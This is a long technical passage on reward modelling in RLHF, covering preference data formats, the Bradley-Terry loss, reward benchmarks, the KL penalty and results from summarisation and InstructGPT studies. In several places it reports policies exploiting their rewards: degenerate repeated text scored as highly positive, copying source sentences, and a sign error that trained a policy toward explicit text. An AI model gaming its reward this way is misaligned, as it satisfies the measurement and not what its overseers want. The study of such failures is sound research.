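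Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the comparisons. On new translations, the ratings model's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 0.13 for the comparisons model. Reinforcement learning raised the translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model. Both correlations are weak, and the ratings model was trained on 800 rated items while the comparisons model was trained on 400 pairs. The study is therefore modest evidence that ratings are better, but it counts against the belief that only comparisons work.

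Later studies disagree with each other. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge paintings under matched conditions, and comparisons did better than ratings on all four overall measures of agreement. The advantage was largest for the vaguest criteria, such as overall quality. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when people judged the same answers singly and in pairs, the two methods gave different results for 58% of 500 comparisons. Random choices between two answers would disagree only half the time, so that figure probably includes ties.

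The best-matched test for language models comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. At the chip company NVIDIA, they collected both kinds of judgement on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated each of two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The table shows the results on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score:

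| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. The two formats also complement each other. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

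### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison only records which completion won, but a policy gradient needs a number for each completion. The link between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every completion has a reward $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

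The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the rewards of A and B into a predicted probability that A is preferred. Equal rewards give 0.5. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.731.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen completion $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

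$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the person chose A in the example, the loss is $-\log 0.731$, or 0.313. The size of the slope of the loss with respect to each reward is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.269, so a training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.269. If the person chose B instead, the loss is 1.313 and the size of the slope is 0.731, so the step pushes the two scores towards each other nearly three times as strongly. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect, since the size of the slope is below 0.01 when the scores differ by 5.

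The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse of two very unequal completions, but real labellers sometimes click carelessly. If a rater answers at random 10% of the time, the probability that they choose A is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. This adjustment barely matters for close pairs, but it limits the loss when a rater makes a mistake on an easy pair. If the model favours one completion by 10 and the rater chose the other, the unadjusted loss is about 10. With the adjustment, no outcome has a probability below 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3.

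Labellers can also rank more than two completions at once. According to Lambert, the labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, ranked between 4 and 9 per prompt. A ranking of 9 contains 36 pairs, but they overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. OpenAI therefore averaged the losses of all pairs from one prompt in a single update. A reward model can instead be fitted with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best completion, then of the best of the rest, and so on. For three completions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking from highest to lowest reward has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486.

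### Why the scores need normalising

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero is. Both completions in a pair usually answer the same prompt, so adding a different number for each prompt would not change the loss either. The best reward model of Wang and colleagues gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on RewardBench. They advise comparing such scores only with those of other answers to the same prompt, since a score of −5 means little on its own. By contrast, their model trained on ratings typically gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful.

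An arbitrary zero point in the reward model's scores can make training without a baseline much slower, as in the three-completion example when every reward rose by 10. A baseline taken from other completions of the same prompt, as in RLOO and GRPO, cancels any number added to all of that prompt's scores, but a running average over many prompts doesn't. A critic has to learn the offset for each prompt. Developers therefore often shift the scores so that they average zero over a reference set of completions. They may also divide by the standard deviation so that training settings chosen for one reward model work with another.

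The size of the difference between two rewards affects the loss, but it depends on how reliably the raters answer as well as on the quality of the completions. Suppose the raters who preferred A 73.1% of the time get tired and answer at random on half the pairs. They now choose A 61.6% of the time, and the best-fitting difference shrinks from 1 to 0.47, although neither completion has changed.

### What Bradley-Terry assumes about people

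The model assumes that everyone judges on the same scale. If 60% of people like concise answers and 40% like detailed ones, the best fit gives concise answers a reward about 0.41 higher. This difference represents a mild preference that nobody holds, and a policy that maximises the reward would write concisely for everyone.

A single reward scale also rules out cyclic preferences. If A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with the same probability, each reward difference is 1, so A's reward exceeds C's by 2 and A must beat C with probability 0.881. A group's preferences can still form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks the completions A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three completions the same reward and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

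Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that how often people choose an answer doesn't show how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so a reward model would assign both improvements about the same difference in reward. They prove that no method given only which answers won can always identify the best language model. In their illustration, one language model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another wins on two other prompts by 0.2 each, and counting wins would select the second.

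Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labellers made more than 25,000 such judgements, each of which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the comparisons alone. This test favours the first model, because only that model was trained on amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts don't follow the bell-shaped curve that Bradley-Terry implies. But Bradley-Terry assumes this about repeated judgements of one pair, and their curve combines thousands of pairs that differ in quality. The point about spelling and medicine doesn't depend on this evidence.

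Labellers can record the strength of a preference with less effort by choosing "slightly better" or "much better", and Lambert notes that developers usually collect such grades and then discard them. For Llama 2, an open model, Meta used the grades to set a margin $m$, which it subtracted inside the loss so that a much better answer needed a larger lead in reward to get the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished. Wang and colleagues found no overall benefit from the margin, but multiplying the loss by $m$ raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. Multiplication makes strong preferences count for more without requiring any particular gap between the rewards. For the pair with rewards 2 and 1 and a strength of 3, the margin version gives a loss of $-\log \sigma(1 - 3)$, or 2.13, while the multiplied version gives 3 times the ordinary loss of 0.313, or 0.94.

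### The network and its training

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. Its output layer turns the hidden state into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with one that returns a single number:

$$r_\phi(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

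Here $h(x, y)$ is the hidden state at the last token, where the network has processed the prompt and the entire completion, and $w$ is a list of new weights. The training program runs the chosen and the rejected completion through the same network and computes the loss from the difference between their scores. Both texts are fixed, so ordinary backpropagation can adjust $w$ and the rest of the network.

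A reward model has to start from a trained language model because preference datasets are small. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter network on 6,766 comparisons, too few to teach it both English and what people prefer. They got better results starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, than from the version without that training or from an older NVIDIA model almost five times as large.

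In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from many starting models and found that the starting model's abilities carried over to the reward model. For example, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better on math than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Training on a mixture of two preference datasets also gave better results on average than training on either alone.

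Developers usually train for only one epoch, or one pass through the data, because most datasets have a single label per pair and a large network can memorise those labels, errors included. Once the network orders every training pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the differences between the scores in each pair grow without limit, which makes the model overconfident. But eight of the 18 best combinations of starting model and data that Malik and colleagues report used two epochs.

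*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models trained as ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry ones. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, especially when the answers to a single prompt were too similar. The experiments used another reward model in place of human judges, so they don't show whether people could sensibly compare answers across prompts.

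For reasoning tasks, Lambert describes two variants that learn from correctness instead of comparisons. An outcome reward model predicts, at every token, whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so it needs labels for the steps. The outcome reward model resembles PPO's critic, but its labels are fixed in advance, while the critic's targets change with the policy.

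### Scoring text that nobody has judged

A reward model must score completions that nobody has labelled, such as the 2 million that Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote in one training run. It can do this because a language model gives similar texts similar hidden states. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, one for accuracy and one for length, and the score is their weighted sum, with both weights starting at zero. In the first comparison, a labeller prefers an accurate summary of length 3, written (1, 3), to an inaccurate one of length 1, written (0, 1). The model had given this outcome a probability of 0.5, so a training step of size 1 changes the weights by 0.5 times the difference between the two lists, to (0.5, 1). The new weights apply to every summary, but they favour length too much, so a long, false summary (0, 4) scores 4 while a short, true one (1, 1) scores 1.5.

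The winner of the first comparison could have been preferred for its accuracy or its length. A second comparison, in which (1, 1) beats (0, 3), separates these two explanations. The model had given that result a probability of only 0.18, so the step is large and the weights become about (1.32, −0.64). The long, false summary now scores −2.5 and the short, true one 0.7. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and if two features always occur together in the data, it is impossible to tell from any amount of that data which one people care about.

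Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much a reward model's ability to generalise helps. Training the translation system directly on the 800 rated translations raised its BLEU score by 0.5. Training it through the reward model, which could score new translations, raised it by 1.1. However, part of that gain may not come from human ratings, because the reward model had also learned from 90,000 other translations scored with BLEU. Kreutzer and colleagues also made the policy sample close to its most probable translations, to keep its output similar to the text the reward model had learned from.

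The labelled completions should resemble what the policy will write. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy or was trained on a different set of prompts, even if it had a top score on their benchmark. Lambert also recommends collecting preferences on completions from the model being trained or its close relatives.

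### Accuracy and its ceiling

To test a reward model, developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, but a perfect model would not reach 100%, because people disagree. *MindTailor* (2026) cites 2023 work by Lianmin Zheng and others in which two people agreed on 81% of comparisons between chatbot answers when neither declared a tie, and on 63% when ties were included.

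The 81% agreement between two people limits how accurately a reward model can predict a single person's label. If all pairs are equally hard, 81% agreement means each person sides with the majority 89.4% of the time, since $0.894^2 + 0.106^2 = 0.81$. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match a single person's label 89.4% of the time. If people instead agree completely on 62% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people still agree 81% of the time, but no model can match more than 81% of the labels. The limit is therefore between 81% and 89%, and a reward model with 80% accuracy on such data might have little left to learn. Yang cites a result from Stiennon and colleagues in which a large enough reward model, with enough data, approached the accuracy of a single person.

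Developers can raise the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy by cleaning the labels. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs, and their agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ignoring outlying labels and removing pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner raised agreement to 0.878. But the discarded pairs are the difficult ones, and a policy will produce many more like them.

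### Benchmarks

Benchmarks can avoid the ceiling by using answers that are objectively right or wrong. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, mostly new questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. One of the six subjects, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones.

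The table shows selected results from 2025. A scalar model returns a number directly, while a judge is a language model that evaluates the answers in words.

| | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | LMUnit, 72B (judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Malik and colleagues' own, 70B (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
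| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| **Average** | **84.1** | **82.1** | **79.5** | **76.1** |

All four had trouble with precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, partly because the format requires a model to prefer the good answer to all three bad ones. A model with an independent 94% chance of preferring the good answer to each bad one would prefer it to all three only 83% of the time.

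These models are more than a year old, so the best scores today are probably higher, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results on it and several others, including RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content despite distracting style. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers that differ in factual or logical correctness.

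A benchmark's labels can also bias its scores towards some reward models. On the hardest chat questions in the first RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' best model scored 85.7 and a Skywork model scored 91.4. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on questions labelled by people, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4, probably because it had been trained on GPT-4's judgements.

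A reward model's accuracy is a better predictor of how well it chooses among completions than of how well it trains a policy with PPO. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 completions, and the quality of the chosen completions had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. For PPO, the score helped to identify poor reward models, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they were trained from the same starting model as the policy.

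### Reward models that reason before they score

A scalar reward model has to compute its score in a single pass through the network, whereas a generative reward model can write a critique, compare the answers or work through the problem before giving its judgement. People can also read and check the reasons it gives.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model judges responses more accurately when it explains its preference first. Their annotators had explained each preference in writing, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write such an explanation and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 90.0 scored by the same model trained to name only the better response. Their best scalar model scored 94.1. They caution that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed structure.

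Stronger judges have since narrowed the gap. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers, beat the best scalar model by 12 points on math, where writing out a solution exposes errors. It trailed by 18 points at recognising answers that stay on topic. Lambert still wrote in September 2026 that generative reward models tend to trail the others on such tests, which is true of average scores but not of every subject. Researchers are also trying to improve judges without retraining them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives a judge written guidance that was developed on 500 of the RewardBench 2 cases and tested on the remaining 1,263.

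The main obstacle to using such a judge in reinforcement learning is the amount of computation it needs. Wang and colleagues estimate that a scalar model needs about as much computation as generating one token, while a model that writes explanations can need as much as generating hundreds. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, also reports that models that write a critique first need much more computation. At 300 tokens per judgement, scoring 2 million completions would require generating 600 million tokens of critique.

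A judge that only compares pairs has another disadvantage, which is that it doesn't score each completion. Ranking eight completions by comparing every pair would take 28 judgements, whereas a scalar model needs eight. Asking the judge to grade each completion separately also takes only eight, but its grades may drift from one completion to the next, as people's ratings do.

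## How the reward model and the policy gradient are combined, and what resulted

In each step of the RLHF training loop, the policy writes text, the reward model scores it, and the policy gradient uses the score to update the policy. The reward model runs only forwards, from text to score, and its parameters stay frozen. Training also penalizes the policy for moving too far from the model it started from, because a policy trained on the score alone can end up writing nonsense.

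### One training step

1. The program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes a completion for each prompt, or several if the baseline comes from other samples, as in RLOO and GRPO.
3. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished completion and returns a score, $r_\phi(x, y)$.
4. The reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from which reinforcement learning starts, computes the probability $\rho(y \mid x)$ that it would have given the same completion. The program then subtracts the KL penalty from the score:

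$$R(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

5. The program subtracts a baseline from $R$ to get the advantages.
6. It updates the policy with PPO, GRPO or another policy gradient, discards the completions and draws new prompts.

Suppose a summary scores 2.0 and the policy is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely to write it as the reference model is. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.4 and the reward is 1.6. If another summary scores 2.1 but the policy is $e^{20}$ times as likely to write it as the reference model is, the penalty is 1.0 and the reward is 1.1. Training would therefore favour the summary with the lower score.

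The penalty can be negative for a single completion, in which case it increases the reward. Its average over the policy's own completions is never negative, because it equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the program can apply each token's share of the penalty at that token, while adding the reward model's score only at the last token.

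The program can treat the penalty as a fixed number when it computes the policy gradient. The standard formula assumes that the reward depends on $\theta$ only through the choice of completion, but the penalty also puts $\pi_\theta$ in the formula for $R$. By the product rule, this adds the term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is always zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient.

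PPO's four networks have different jobs in this loop:

| Network | Starting point | Changes during reinforcement learning? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A language model, usually fine-tuned on examples of the task | Yes | Writes the completions |
| Reference model | The same language model | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | A language model fitted to human judgements | No | Scores the completions |
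| Critic | Often a copy of the reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward, as a baseline |

The policy, reward model and critic can differ in size, although Stiennon and colleagues made all three equal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained their largest InstructGPT policy, which had 175 billion parameters, against a reward model with only 6 billion. The smaller reward model saved computation, and they had found that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

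Using one network as both policy and reward model would save memory, but Ziegler and colleagues could not make this work. The policy trained on far more completions than there were labels, so the reward model needed many passes over the same labels to keep up, and it overfitted. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the critic, because updates to a shared critic could damage the policy's language ability early in training.

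### What the KL penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy, without the penalty, to continue passages from novels. The reward came from a classifier that estimated whether a text was positive. For three unrelated passages, the policy wrote the same continuation, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's estimated probability that such output was positive averaged 99.97%.

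The classifier was itself the true reward in this test, so predicting its scores more accurately would not have helped. It was trained on Amazon reviews, so its scores were unreliable for text that no reviewer would write. A reward model has the same weakness because it learns from completions that resemble the reference model's. The main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy generating text that the reward model can score reliably.

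The penalty also keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one completion. Ziegler and colleagues tried replacing it with a bonus for randomness, but the policy produced more varied gibberish. In their style experiments, the penalty was part of the task, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while it was trained to get the lowest ratings. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished.

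Two runs with the same $\beta$ can end up at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL divergence, and the program raised or lowered $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to reach it. Their target for positive continuations was 10. Over 24 tokens, this means the policy made its typical token about 1.5 times as probable as the reference model did.

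### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty included, the best possible policy has an exact formula. For one prompt, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} \right]$$

Define a candidate policy that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z$ so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

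Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective, $\rho$ cancels and leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

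In the three-completion example, A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and 3. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policies are:

| | A | B | C | Expected reward before the penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| $\beta = 5$ | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.02 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.36 | 0.63 |
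| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.61 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it concentrate on the completion with the highest reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's completions.

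The values of $\beta$ that developers choose would hardly restrain a policy that reached this optimum. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$. In the Bradley-Terry model, if one completion's reward is 1 higher than another's, 73% of people prefer it. At the optimum, the same difference would multiply the odds of the policy producing that completion rather than the other by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. In practice, the length of training also restrains the policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model and found that policies were still well short of it after 2 million completions, though longer training largely closed the gap.

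Reinforcement learning is still needed even when the formula is known, because computing $Z$ means summing over every possible completion. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy by drawing many completions from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works only if the optimal policy stays close to the reference model. If it favours completions that the reference model produces once in a million times, even a large sample will contain hardly any of them.

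### A test with a known reward

Researchers can directly check whether a reward model can adequately replace the judge it learned from only if they know the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used the sentiment classifier in place of a human judge. For each query, the classifier picked the most positive of four continuations, and the reward model learned only from these choices. They then used the classifier to score the policy trained with the reward model, and compared it with a policy trained directly on the classifier's scores.

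With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the policy did nearly as well as with direct access to the classifier, which then scored every continuation, or 2 million in a run of the usual length. Early in training, the reward model sometimes made learning faster than direct access did, as Christiano and colleagues had seen with simulated robots.

The test with the simulated judge is the clearest evidence that optimising a prediction can replace optimising the judgement, because nobody's opinion affects the measurement. But the conditions were favourable, since the judge never contradicted itself and was a small neural network, which is probably easier for another network to imitate than a person is. The policy also had a KL target of 8, so the test does not cover stronger optimisation.

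### Style from 5,000 comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues used human labellers to train GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in either a positive, happy style or a vividly descriptive one. Their program gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in roughly the right place.

Three labellers voted on each of 1,024 passages to evaluate the policies. The policy trained on 5,000 labels beat the starting model on 88% of passages for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Training on 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement, and the resulting policy won only 52% and 53% of direct comparisons with the 5,000-label policy for the two styles.

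The labellers also preferred the positive policy to one trained on the review classifier on 77% of passages. A modest number of judgements about the task itself produced a better policy than a classifier built for a related task.

### Summarisers that learned to copy

Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues' policies for Reddit posts and news articles did extremely well according to the labellers. The table shows how often the policy trained on 60,000 labels won:

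| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, then trained on human feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last two rows are suspicious because a policy that beats human writers 96% of the time should not lose to a program that copies the opening of the post. The explanation was that the policy had also learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

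The policy's output began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with a greeting or a similar preamble. The starting model also avoided preambles, so training on the learned reward may have added only the copying.

Copying helped keep the policy's summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. They found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the fine-tuned model, which often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. The researchers had instructed the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. A labeller in a hurry could also check for copied sentences much faster than for accuracy.

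Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something different from what the researchers wanted the policy to learn. On both the sentiment task and the Reddit task, researchers agreed with labellers only about 40% of the time, much less often than with each other. The reward model and the policy gradient had both worked, and the policy had learned what the labellers preferred.

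### Labels before, during or between runs

A reward model can be trained offline, on completions that the starting model wrote before policy training, or online, on completions that people judge as the policy writes them during training. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels fastest at the start and had three quarters of the additional labels by the middle of a run. They retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times per run, each time on all the labels collected so far.

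The two approaches tied on style. For summaries, labellers preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. These figures are uncertain because they come from single training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. In the same comparisons, labellers preferred the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

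Online labelling also made the software complicated, since an error in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead. Developers collect a batch of labels, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect labels on the new policy's completions. People can take their time over each batch, and the reward model is still trained on completions from recent policies.

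### Better summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches and put much more effort into the labelling. Labellers first went through paid training. For each comparison, they wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before reading the post, then chose a summary and recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the least reliable. In one check, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

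The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from the current policy, the starting model, other models and the people who wrote the posts. Most comparisons have a single label. Combining three labels per comparison would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues preferred to label more pairs. Leaving out uncertain labels made the reward model less accurate.

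Each policy wrote a million summaries during training. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was fine-tuned only on the posters' summaries. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries even more often. Those summaries tended to be longer, which accounted for about a third of the policy's lead over the fine-tuned model of the same size. After a correction for length, the rate at which people preferred them to the posters' summaries was still about 65%.

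Labellers rating summaries from 1 to 7 gave a 7 to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 20% of the fine-tuned model's and 23% of those the Reddit posters wrote. The policy also summarised news articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, and labeling took thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford the obvious control, which was to pay people to spend a similar amount of time writing excellent summaries and then fine-tune a model on those. Their results therefore show that RLHF beats imitating ordinary Reddit users, but leave open whether it beats imitating careful writers.

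### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They hired about 40 contractors and trained versions of GPT-3 in three stages:

- **Fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the models learned to imitate them.
- **Reward modelling.** Contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the fine-tuned models and some from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.
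- **Reinforcement learning.** The policies answered 31,000 customer prompts, for which no human labels existed, and PPO trained them on the reward model's scores.

People preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But these comparisons combine the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Against the largest model that had only been fine-tuned, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, which is a better estimate of what the reward model and reinforcement learning added.

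InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text in the prompt. It was no less biased than GPT-3 in tests of stereotypes. It sometimes accepted false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

Labellers who had not supplied the training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had. When Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

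Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding next-token training on the original pretraining text to each update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[ \log \pi_\theta(w) \big]$$

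The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Raising $\beta$ worked less well than adding this text. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores, probably because a larger $\beta$ limits useful and harmful changes alike.

The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second sustained for a day.

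### Where preference rewards fit in current recipes

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents these three stages as the standard pipeline, but notes that companies usually repeat them and keep updating the preference data and reward models. The main change since 2022 is that many tasks no longer use a preference reward model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a split in which models are trained on math and code through reinforcement learning with answer checkers, and on open-ended tasks through preference methods. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training.

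The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why its reinforcement learning did not use a learned reward model. A program can check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data, and a reward model's errors could have outweighed the useful part of the gradient.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reinforcement learning first with a preference reward model, then with answer checkers for math and code. Its developers left math and competitive programming out of the preference stage because including math prompts in early experiments had lowered the score on the 2025 AIME competition by 2%. They also used only prompts from the reward model's training data, since unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. Large reward models, such as those with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar completions better.

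*Rufus-Air* (2026) puts the preference stage last, after reinforcement learning on reasoning and code. This stage uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but ignores the dataset's answers and labels. An open 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scores the policy's own completions, and the program subtracts a length penalty from the score. The recipe needs no new human labels, but it still depends on the judgements the reward model learned from.

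Yang says in her 2026 lecture that nearly all open-source models now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air's developers considered DPO but wanted the reward to apply to what the policy currently writes, rather than to a fixed set of answers.

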